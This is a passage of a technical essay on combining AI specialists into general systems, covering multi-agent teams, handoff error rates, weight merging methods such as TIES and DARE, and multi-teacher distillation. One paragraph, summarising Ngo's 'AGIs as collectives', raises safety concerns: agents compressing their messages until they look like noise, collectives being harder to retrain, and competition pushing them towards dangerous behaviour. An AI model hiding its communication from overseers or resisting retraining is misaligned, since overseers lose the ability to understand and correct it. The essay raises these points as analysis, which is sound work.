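Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service tasks from τ²-Bench. They compared one agent with a team of three that used the same model. One member talked to the customer, another worked with the database and a third advised on company policy. Across about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers, the team scored 28 points lower on average when it and the single agent could write the same number of tokens. The team also scored lower in the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain. When Yang and Shi removed the limit in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent's score, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

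The team's design was flawed because the member that planned the work never saw the exact descriptions of the functions that the database agent could call. The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer, and changing it turned one tie into a ten-point win for the team. So the study is evidence against this particular team more than against teams in general. Still, it fits a wider pattern. Yang and Shi point out that studies which hold computing budgets equal often find that a single agent does as well as a team or better.

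### What handoffs cost

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven multi-agent systems, which failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure from more than 1,600 records of these systems at work. Some came from the systems' design, some from misunderstandings between agents, and some from missing or careless checks. MCP and A2A can't prevent most of these failures, because a message can be in the right format and still leave out what the recipient needs to know. Cemri and colleagues found that adding a verification step helped, but they did not expect better models to be enough, since an organisation of capable individuals can still fail if its structure is bad.

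Even rare failures add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and a different agent does each one. Each agent does its step correctly 99% of the time and passes the result on correctly 98% of the time. The chance that both go well is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, and the chance that they go well 20 times in a row is 0.9702²⁰, or about 55%.

A single agent that did every step itself with 99% reliability would succeed 82% of the time, because it would have no handoffs. Specialists therefore have to be more reliable at each step to make up for their handoffs. In this example, they would succeed more often than the single agent only if it got less than about 97% of the steps right.

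Checking and retrying can recover most of the loss:

| What the agents do about errors | Chance that the job succeeds (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 |
| Check perfectly at the end, and start again once if the job failed | 79 |
| Check after every step, catch half of the errors and retry once | 73 |
| Check after every step, catch 90% of the errors and retry once | 93 |
| The same, but half of the errors recur on the retry | 71 |
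| Have three agents do every step and take the majority result | 95 |

If the checker is reasonably good, checking after every step works better than a perfect check at the end and wastes less work. With a 90% catch rate, the agents repeat about one step in every two jobs, although each job needs 20 checks. If they instead start again after a failed final check, they repeat the whole job almost half the time.

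The fifth row is probably closer to reality than the fourth. If an agent failed because it misunderstood the task, it is likely to misunderstand it again, and a checker that uses the same model may miss the same mistake. Voting has the same weakness. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus to make long jobs reliable. The last row shows how well that can work when errors are independent, but three copies of one model tend to go wrong on the same questions. Even using different models may not help much. In the ORCH experiment, a simple vote among three models scored lower than the best one alone.

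All these figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors at different steps are independent and that any uncorrected error ruins the job. Real chains can do better, because a later agent may notice an earlier mistake or the mistake may not matter. They can also do worse. In one case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), later agents in a pipeline did not check whether the evidence they received had any substance, and the pipeline still produced a confident probability.

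The 98% figure for handoffs may also be too high. In Yang and Shi's teams, when the planner ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Some of the departures may have been harmless or even corrections, since the planner did not have the function descriptions.

### Narrow specialists or copies of a general model

A group of agents that can each do nearly everything differs from a patchwork of narrow ones. Ngo (2020) called such a group a collective AGI in *AGIs as collectives*. Its members are much alike and may start as identical copies. Because each member is generally intelligent, it can change roles as needed, which a narrow service cannot. Ngo expected that even if developers trained only one AGI, they would have good reason to copy it and let the copies share what they learned, which would create a collective.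 He compared this to human history, where it took millions of people learning from one another to take over the world from the chimpanzees, because no individual was intelligent enough to do it alone.

Only the patchwork fits the old argument, in which generality comes from combining parts that lack it. A collective is general from the start, and combining its members adds speed, scale and perhaps depth. A patchwork loses a skill if the only agent that has it drops out, such as the only one that can read filings, but in a collective another member can take over.

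Ngo also asked whether a collective would be safer than a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work. A collective might be easier to understand, because its members have to communicate in a shared language. A reader replied that if the agents could send only limited amounts of data, they would compress their messages until they looked like noise. A collective might also be harder to retrain, because it is difficult to tell which members deserve credit for a group's result. Members with different goals might make the whole less single-minded, but competition among them could also push it towards dangerous behaviour. Ngo thought the answer would depend mainly on how developers trained the members, and did not favour either design overall.

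He did expect a single system to be more efficient, because training fits its parts together closely. He wrote that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. A collective's advantage is that its members can change how they cooperate, which is far easier than redesigning a brain.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider four routes from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. In one, many AGI agents coordinate, for example as a fully automated company. Human companies need layers of managers because nobody can talk to thousands of employees, but an AGI chief executive could, so a very large group might work with a simple structure.

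Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having specialists. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI groups is "often superficial". Developers give copies of one general model different instructions, or let the copies divide the work among themselves, and the gains often come from parallel work. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve the kind of synergy found in diverse human groups.

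The experiments mostly support this description. Kim and colleagues' large gain in financial analysis came from teams in which every agent used the same model. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. If so, the specialists in such teams were largely sets of instructions that one agent could have followed in turn. But beyond a certain library size, the agent starts to choose the wrong skill, especially when several are easily confused, though sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps.

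Copies can still gain something from talking to one another. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares isolated copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, with copies in teams. Only the best attempt counts, so adding isolated agents can't lower the score, but 20 of them already achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Teams kept improving for longer. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 1.27% in teams and by 0.64% in isolation. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one large team or 100 isolated agents. At equal cost, teams of ten overtook agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model. However, picking the best attempt requires a reliable way to score attempts, which many real jobs lack. *Avalon-M1* notes that adding agents also brings diminishing returns with stronger models, citing Anthropic's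 tests with teams of 1 to 100 Claude agents on 24-hour tasks.

Teams of different models are a better test of the patchwork hypothesis, because their members know different things. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The team scored lower than its best member on all five benchmarks, usually by only a point or two. On HLE, the best model scored 29% alone and the team scored 28%. When the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each question, it reached 36%. Picking the right answer whenever any member had it would have given 47.5%. Some of the gap between 36% and 47.5% is luck, since four attempts by a single model would also include more right answers than one attempt.

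The teams diluted expert knowledge by compromising. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's reasoning for the correct order. When that agent explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, another suggested moving it up a little as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams fell further behind the expert, even when everyone knew who the expert was. Compromising also made the teams hard to sabotage, because it diluted bad advice too. The exercise used small, older models, and newer ones may defer to experts more sensibly. Agents in a patchwork might also avoid the problem by hiring the best supplier for each task instead of voting, though someone would need to know which supplier is best.

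## Merging the weights of several models

Teams of agents lose time and accuracy when they pass work to one another. Weight merging avoids these handoffs by combining several models into one model of the same size, which takes no more compute to run than a single specialist. It also needs no further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a low-compute alternative to running several models side by side or retraining one.

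### Task vectors

Suppose a developer trains a base model further on mathematics to get one specialist, and on program code to get another. The three models have the same weights in the same places, with different values. Merging the specialists takes three steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's. The result is the specialist's task vector, a list of how much the extra training changed each weight.
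2. Add the task vectors together and multiply the sum by a number, λ.
3. Add the result to the base model's weights.

With *n* specialists and λ = 1/*n*, these steps give the plain average of the specialists' weights, which for a single specialist is just its own weights. Plain averaging became popular after the 2022 paper *Model Soups*. As *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) recounts, *Model Soups* showed that averaging models fine-tuned with different training settings can improve accuracy without adding computation when the model is run.

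Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and chose λ by trying different values on held-out examples. They also subtracted task vectors, which moves a model away from a task instead of towards it.

### Interference, TIES and DARE

Suppose a network has only two weights. Training one specialist raised the first weight by 2 and lowered the second by 1, so its task vector is (2, −1). The other specialist's task vector is (1, 3), and the average of the two is (1.5, 1). Averaging raises the second weight by 1, although one specialist's training raised it by 3 and the other's lowered it by 1, so the merged network preserves neither specialist's changes.

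*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) calls this interference. It can also happen when no two models change a weight in opposite directions. If one of six specialists changes a weight by 3 and the other five leave it alone, averaging reduces the change to 0.5. The paper's method, TIES, first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, usually the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the remaining changes to each weight and keeps the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign, ignoring zeros.

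Without trimming, TIES turns the example into (1.5, 3). Both changes to the first weight are positive, so it averages them. The changes to the second weight add up to 2, which is positive, so TIES keeps the second specialist's 3 and drops the first specialist's −1. This prevents the two changes from cancelling out, but the merged model loses the first specialist's change to that weight.

On seven language tasks with the model T5-Large, plain averaging scored 59.6% and TIES scored 74.4%. The separate specialists averaged 88.8%, and one model trained on all seven tasks together scored 88.1%. Choosing better signs can close much of a gap like this. In another experiment by Yadav and colleagues, taking the signs from a jointly trained model raised the merged score from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. But a developer who already has the jointly trained model has little reason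 to merge.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents DARE, which randomly sets a share *p* of the changes in each task vector to zero before merging. It multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*), which keeps the expected total the same. If *p* is 0.9, each remaining change becomes ten times as large, and two specialists both keep a change to the same weight only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely conflict. In the two-weight example with *p* = 0.5, DARE might keep only the 2 and the 3, which double to give (4, 0) and (0, 6) and average to (2, 3). A single draw like this is very noisy, but in a large network the errors mostly cancel out.

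Merging can work well. Yu and colleagues combined a specialist in following instructions with one in mathematics, both made from Llama 2. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the first specialist scored 2.2% and the second 64.2%. Task arithmetic produced a model that scored 66.3% and was almost as good at following instructions as the first specialist. Adding DARE made little difference. But merging the same mathematics specialist with one in programming worked badly. The merged model scored 8.5% on a programming test, compared with 23.8% for the programming specialist.

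### Why the models need a common base

Both models must have the same architecture, meaning the same layers with the same sizes and connections, so that each weight has a counterpart in the other model.

Even then, averaging the weights can fail, because the units inside a network can swap places, along with their connections, without affecting its output. For example, suppose two small networks each subtract one positive number from another. In one, the upper unit carries the first number and the lower unit carries the second, and their connections to the output have weights of 1 and −1. In the other, the units are swapped, so the weights are −1 and 1. Both networks subtract correctly, but averaging them sets both output weights to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and nothing makes two separately trained networks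 end up with the same one.

Specialists made from the same base model start with their units in the same order, and further training usually changes the weights too little to disturb that order. Yu and colleagues found that most changes from fine-tuning were smaller than 0.002. They also tested a programming specialist made from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with a lot of further training on code. When they subtracted Llama 2's weights from the specialist's, instead of Code Llama's, the differences were much larger, and dropping just 10% of them with DARE cut the specialist's score on a programming test from 63.4% to zero.

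Researchers can sometimes merge models without a common base by reordering the models' units first. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that an equal average of two independently trained networks' weights often performs very badly, and that straight-line averaging typically requires either shared early training or this kind of alignment. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) aligned and merged independently trained image classifiers.

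*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) went further and merged a network that recognises handwritten digits with one that recognises clothing. This is closer to the old argument than most merging research because both networks are narrow, but they are also small and share an architecture. The method reorders the units so that the two networks' computations interfere with each other as little as possible, and the merged output is roughly the sum of the two original outputs. The merged model therefore covers both tasks but shows little sign of integrating them, even though it is a single network.

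Merging models of different shapes is harder still. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut larger specialists down to the shape of a general model with 3 billion weights, then mixed 0.5% to 2.5% of the result into that model. All the models came from the Qwen family. On ranking search results, their better method raised the average score from 13.75% to 15.17%, but mixing in random noise instead raised it to 14.52%, more than half of the gain. The evidence from programming is a little stronger, since the method raised the score by 1.6 points and noise lowered it. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that existing methods largely assume a shared base or at least compatible shapes, and *Model Merging* (2026) calls merging dissimilar large models "largely unsolved".

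A chess engine such as Stockfish and a protein predictor such as AlphaFold 3 have different layers and were not trained from a common base model. Reshaping one network to match the other would pair unrelated weights. It is also unclear whether the merged network should take chess positions or molecules as input.

Weight merging therefore can't combine the narrow systems in the old argument into a general one. The specialists that developers merge today are mostly versions of one language model, which was general before anyone specialised it. Yu and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities that the base model already has. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, which fits this view but doesn't prove it, since a small change to billions of weights could still add a new ability.

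### How much each extra specialist adds

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what happens as the number of specialists grows. They used base models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and trained nine specialists from each, in five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged different selections by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, for a total of 10,866 merged models. The expected loss, a measure of error, closely followed the formula

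*L* = *L*∞(*N*) + *A*(*N*)/(*k* + *b*),

where *N* is the number of weights in the model, *k* is the number of specialists and *b* is a small constant. The first term is a floor that no number of specialists can get below, and it falls as the model gets larger. When *b* is near zero, the second term is *A* for one specialist, *A*/2 for two and *A*/5 for five. Five specialists therefore remove 80% of it, and going from five to nine removes only another 9%. In the measurements, merges of five had typically achieved 85% of the improvement between one and nine specialists, and merges of six had achieved 90%.

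The formula has this shape because merging averages the task vectors. Each task vector combines a part shared by all the specialists with its own deviation. Averaging *k* of them keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the deviations by *k*. The extra loss is approximately proportional to that variance. The floor is the loss of the base model with the average task vector added, so adding specialists brings the merged model closer to an average of them all but does not give it each specialist's full strength.

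A larger base model helped a lot. With all nine specialists merged, the loss fell from 0.739 for the smallest model to 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights. The choice of merging method mattered much less. With eight specialists at that larger size, the four methods differed by about 2%.

The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a worked solution it has not seen. A loss of 0.739 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 48%, and a loss of 0.430 means about 65%. The loss doesn't measure whether the final answer is right, since a model can predict nearly every token of a solution and still get a crucial number wrong. When Wang and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks on two Llama models, the scores were noisier and levelled off after about three specialists had been merged.

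For *k* = 1, Wang and colleagues averaged over all the specialists, including the chemistry specialist's loss on algebra. The falling curve therefore shows that a merged model performs better across the domains than a typical specialist, but the merged model may still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist. The tests also cover one domain at a time, so they provide little evidence about integration. The nine domains are closely related, and the specialists all had the same training recipe, although a smaller check with 16 domains, including Japanese, Korean and medicine, followed the same curve.

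### Merges that fail

Merging looks less dependable when the specialists come from many different developers. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on twelve public specialists for each of four base models, using 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, but it gained only about 1% when merging all twelve specialists and beat the base only about half the time when merging two. TIES stayed very close to the base, and two more elaborate methods got worse as the number of specialists grew. Most of the specialists were worse than the base on these general benchmarks, so the small gain from task arithmetic is more impressive than it looks. But the study doesn't show how much of each specialist's own skill the merged models kept.

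In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged 25 random groups of eight specialists, all made from the same base, and tested the merged models on the specialists' own tasks. Only one group stayed within 10% of the specialists' performance. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-hit task fell by more than 30%. The losses varied widely between tasks. In one merge of eight specialists made from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on a small yes-or-no test about pronouns fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far worse than guessing.

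The same tasks tended to suffer whichever merging method Cao and colleagues used, so they attribute the losses more to the combination of tasks than to the method. Conflicts between the specialists' weight changes were a poor predictor of how well a merge would work, but merges did worse when the specialists represented inputs differently inside the network. There is a geometric reason to expect this. If two specialists' internal states for the same input are a distance Δ apart, no single state can be closer than Δ/2 to both. With more specialists, all a distance Δ from one another, the best compromise is further from each of them.

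Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, studied 22 merges of language models. Fifteen were harmless and seven collapsed, with nothing in between. One of the collapses came from two strong specialists in closely related fields:

| Model | Grade-school mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 84.4 | 34.1 |
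| Programming specialist | 81.8 | 59.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 22.0 | 13.4 |
| Merged by TIES | 67.2 | 17.7 |
| Merged by PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method | 81.4 | 51.2 |

Each specialist could solve more than 80% of the mathematics problems, but the plain merge solved only 22%. Lee and colleagues found that they could often predict such failures from the weights alone. Their score rises with the variance between the task vectors and with the share of the combined change that the merge applies. A high score identified five of the seven collapses with no false alarms, and 12 of 14 predictions made before testing were correct. The number of opposite signs, the conflict that TIES resolves, predicted collapses in the wrong direction. The size of the changes was a much better predictor.

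More training can make specialists harder to merge. Lee and colleagues trained one small model further on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging the two did no harm. They then continued the training at five times the learning rate, so each step changed the weights more. Both specialists got better at predicting text in their own domains, but the merged model scored 20 points below the base model.

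PRISM prevents most of these collapses by averaging the task vectors, keeping only the largest changes, and shrinking those. When it merged the mathematics and programming specialists, it changed about 0.1% of the weights it worked on, and the total change was 2.2% as large as in the plain average. The repaired model is therefore mostly the base model. It did better than the base on four programming tests, but it scored 30.2% on a harder set of mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist. Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, but merging can also weaken safety training (see "Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole"). Developers who want to keep more of what the specialists learned can use the merged weights as a starting point for distillation.

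## Training one model from several specialist teachers

Weight merging involves no training that could repair the damage when the specialists' changes conflict. Several developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, instead used distillation to finish their 2026 models. They made copies of one model, trained each copy in a different domain, and then trained a single student model to match all of them. Like a merged model, the student usually takes no more computing power to run than one specialist.

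### DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. After pre-training both on more than 32 trillion tokens, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each target domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples in its domain and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists to reason briefly or at length. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers and distilled them into one student model.

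This last step replaced a stage in which DeepSeek had run reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains what goes wrong with such mixtures. As the number of domains grows, each one supplies only a few of the examples in a training step, which weakens its signal and makes the domains harder to balance. NVIDIA kept the mixed stage but added distillation after it. Its model has 550 billion weights and went through these stages:

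1. Pre-training on 20 trillion tokens.
2. Fine-tuning on examples from many domains.
3. Reinforcement learning on all the domains together, which produced the student.
4. Training of more than ten teachers, partly in parallel with the student. They covered software engineering, office work, web search, command-line work, customer service, output formats, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, chat, factual accuracy, general reasoning and competitive programming.
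5. A short warm-up, in which the student learned from some of the teachers' training data.
6. Two rounds of distillation. After the first, NVIDIA made new teachers from the improved student and distilled those too.

Other developers use similar recipes for models of very different sizes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion weights each, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling four teachers into a model small enough to run on a user's device. The recipe also makes it easier to divide the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the developers could train and evaluate their two specialists, one for agent work and one for helpfulness and safety, independently before combining them.

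### How a teacher rates each token

The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it has written itself. The student answers a question, and the question's domain determines which teacher rates the answer. At each position, the teacher reads the text so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities, *p*, towards the teacher's, *q*, by reducing the sum

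*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

over the possible tokens. *D* is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

*D* = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. If training moves the student to (0.8, 0.2), *D* falls to 0.04.

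Reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, so a student that writes 2,000 tokens gets no direct signal about which ones mattered, whereas a teacher rates every token. Having the student write the answer also helps it learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it only copied the teacher's answers, it would get no practice at continuing after errors the teacher never makes. But a student can pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on (see "Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole").

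Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's rating to use. DeepSeek computes the sum over its whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA and Motif 3's developers use only the token the student wrote. In the example, that gives log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 if the student wrote the first token and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 if it wrote the second. The average is still 0.51, but each estimate is noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, whereas NVIDIA found that using more of the teacher's probabilities did not help and sometimes hurt.

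### How much Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from its teachers

NVIDIA compared the student before and after distillation with the teacher for each domain. The last column shows how much of the gap the student closed:

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Teacher (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173 |
| Customer service | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90 |
| Fixing software | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88 |
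| Office tasks | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86 |
| Web research | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67 |
| Competitive programming | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17 |

The student picked up most of its teachers' skills as agents but little of the reasoning teacher's improvement on HLE. NVIDIA's explanation is that the method works best when the student can already produce the right steps and only needs to choose them more often. For example, an agent that sometimes checks a file before editing it can learn to do so every time. But the reasoning teacher had learned new lines of reasoning from data the student never saw. If the student rarely starts such a line by itself, the teacher has few chances to reward it.

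The warm-up accounts for much of the gain on some tasks. Without it, distillation raised scores to only 35.3% on office tasks and 33.0% on web research. Many of the teachers had been trained on different examples than the student and reasoned differently, so NVIDIA thinks they could not evaluate the student's answers well until the warm-up made the models more similar. On HLE, the warm-up made almost no difference.

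### Specialists that have drifted

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, studied this problem with six specialists made from one student with 35 billion weights. The domains were instruction following, perception, business tasks for agents, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning in a specific domain. Each specialist went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which took it further from the student than in most earlier studies. The researchers then tried to combine the six with different methods, and measured how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered:

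| Model | Average score | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Student before combining | 70.10 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on the specialists' correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7 |
| Plain average of the weights | 70.96 | 24.1 |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| TIES, the best weight merge | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| Best earlier distillation method | 72.95 | 79.8 |
| New recipe | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 73.67 | 100 |

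The specialists gained only 3.57 points on average, so the new recipe's lead over the best earlier method is about 0.6 points. Many of the benchmarks are also internal to the company, Kuaishou. But Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with public models and data, where the student started at 44.1 and specialists in medicine, law, finance, tool use and instruction following averaged 71.0. The new recipe recovered 97.5% of this much larger gain, and the best earlier method recovered 94.1%. This is strong evidence that distillation can combine such specialists, but weaker evidence that this particular recipe is needed.

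Liang and colleagues measure drift by comparing the student's 32 most likely tokens at a given position with the specialist's. The overlap is the share of tokens that are on both lists. At the start, it ranged from 85.5% for perception to 68.8% for general reasoning, the domain that also lagged furthest behind after distillation.

The formula for *D* helps to explain why low overlap makes learning slow. A network gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For each token, a training step pushes the score up in proportion to

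*p* × (*D* − log(*p*/*q*)).

In the two-token example, the push towards the teacher's most probable token is 0.5 × (0.51 + 0.59) = 0.55. If the student had given that token a probability of only 0.01, *D* would be more than four times as large, at 2.22, but the push would be 0.01 × (2.22 + 4.50) = 0.07, about an eighth as strong. The student would learn more slowly even though it was further from the teacher. It would also write the token only about once in a hundred tries, so training would seldom cover how the teacher would continue from there.

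Liang and colleagues therefore start from a plain average of the student and all six specialists. The average is a mediocre model, but it raised the overlap in every domain, to 75.3% for general reasoning. Without this start, the main stage of the recipe recovered 71.4% of the gain instead of 91.3%. Three other choices mattered:

- **Questions.** The student practises on questions that the specialist gets right and the original student gets wrong, and later retries those it still fails. With random questions, recovery fell to 77.4%, probably because the two models already agreed on most of them.
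- **Balance.** Each specialist counts equally. When every token counted equally, domains with long answers dominated and recovery fell to 60.7%.
- **Memory.** A frozen copy of the averaged model acts as one more teacher, which keeps the student from drifting too far from its starting point. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8%.

A short second stage then repaired the weakest domain and brought recovery to 97.0%. The two stages took less than a day on 32 chips, not counting the time to train the specialists. Liang and colleagues have since used the method with dozens of specialists. At that scale, training long enough for the slowest domain takes a lot of compute.

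### The see-saw between domains

Improving a model in one domain often makes it worse in another. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a programming model distilled from five specialists, calls this the "see-saw effect" and describes it as common when developers merge specialists.

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made five specialists from one model that handles both text and images. The original model scored 51.3% at finding the right place to click on a screen, and the specialist for that task scored 79.7%. The specialist in science and mathematics scored 15.9% on the same task, so its training had destroyed most of the original model's ability to do it.

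Combining the specialists undid this damage. The plain merge scored 77.0% on the screen task, and 50 steps of distillation raised that to 78.3%. The final model averaged 69.8% over all five domains, while no single specialist averaged more than 68.4%. In most domains it was slightly worse than the best specialist for that domain, and those best scores averaged 70.9%.

Plain merging did much better here than in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Before any distillation, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the original model and the best specialists. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also reports that a merged model kept most of its specialists' gains and beat them on several tests. Liang and colleagues expect merging to work well when specialists stay close to the model they were all trained from, so developers may need distillation mainly for specialists that have moved further from it.

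Distillation can also improve one domain while making another worse. The basic method raised the score of Liang and colleagues' student model from 76.9 to 81.5 in business understanding but lowered it from 72.9 to 69.3 on business tasks for agents. The agent tasks have long answers and received the largest share of the training, so giving a domain more weight does not necessarily keep its score from falling. Even the repair stage in the full method raised general reasoning by about two points but lowered two other domains by almost a point each.

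### Using the skills together

A student that recovers most of the specialists' performance on their own tests has good coverage of their skills. Integrating those skills is harder. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested integration in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* by training models with 8 billion weights on separate skills and then giving them tasks that need two skills at once.

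One student learned from a programming teacher and a teacher for long documents. It improved on tests of each skill, but on programming questions about long stretches of code it scored 44%, exactly as before. The two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Other pairs of skills gave mixed results:

| Skills taught separately | Test that combines them | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and tool use | Fixing software | 6.6 | 8.1 |
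| Mathematics and long documents | Calculations from documents | 55.4 | 60.6 |
| Mathematics and long documents | Long mathematics problems | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| Programming and long documents | Questions about long code | 44.0 | 44.0 |

On average, these students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. The teachers were stronger outside models, so this gap is weaker evidence of a problem than the fact that two of the four scores did not rise at all. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of the skills did about as badly, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to distillation.

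Wang and colleagues also found that students lost ability outside their training tasks. On problems like those they had trained on, students scored 96% to 103% as high as their teachers. On harder mathematics, their averages were 2% to 16% below those of the model they had started from. The specialist teachers had lost even more ability, but this was not the only cause, since students of a stronger outside teacher also got worse. The training data was at least part of the cause. One student had trained only on grade-school mathematics. When the researchers replaced 10% of its problems with broader ones, it scored higher than the starting model on all five mathematics tests. Large developers train on far more varied data, so their models may lose less ability, but in a small test on a model with 235 billion weights, Wang and colleagues found no sign that size alone solves the problem.

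Nemotron 3 Ultra shows a hint of integration. It beat its command-line teacher at command-line work, especially data science, and NVIDIA suspects that the student used something it learned from the office-work teacher. If so, one specialist's skill improved performance in another's domain, which a system that only switched between the two specialists could not have achieved. But NVIDIA did not test this by training a student without the office-work teacher.

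### Teachers from other families

The specialists in Liang and colleagues' experiment all started as copies of the student. A student learns much less from teachers that come from elsewhere. In *Latent-MOPD*, Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained the same small student, with 1.5 billion weights, separately on two sets of teachers. Training on three specialists from its own lineage closed 90% of the gap between the student and the best teacher on each test. Training on three models from other developers, with 7 billion weights each, closed 16%. The outside teachers were better at mathematics, but their student scored 36.5% on a contest where the student taught by the related specialists scored 46.0%.

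Part of the difference may come from size, since a small model can't always do what a larger one does. Fang and colleagues closed up to 27% of the gap by also matching the numbers inside the networks. Even the outside teachers in this experiment were built on Qwen models, like the student. *MOPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a student of 30 billion weights. A separately trained teacher with 235 billion weights did much worse than teachers made from the student, and training collapsed with one version of the method.

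Models from different families often divide text into different tokens, which makes it hard to compare their probabilities. One might split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and another into "unh" and "appy". *SimCT* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing short stretches of text that both models can produce, and improves on methods that use only the shared tokens. *X-Token* (2026) combined teachers from three families and gained 1.3 points over the best single teacher. So models from different families can be combined, but *ACTD* (2026) describes this as largely unexplored. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) tested its method only on models with fewer than 8 billion weights.

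Training on a teacher's written output works more easily across model families than having the teacher rate the student's answers token by token. NVIDIA trained its reasoning teacher on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, along with some reinforcement learning, and the teacher's score on HLE rose from 25.6% to 32.1%. A chatbot could likewise train on Stockfish's moves, but Stockfish could not rate the chatbot's answers token by token, because it has no probabilities for the words the chatbot uses to explain a move.

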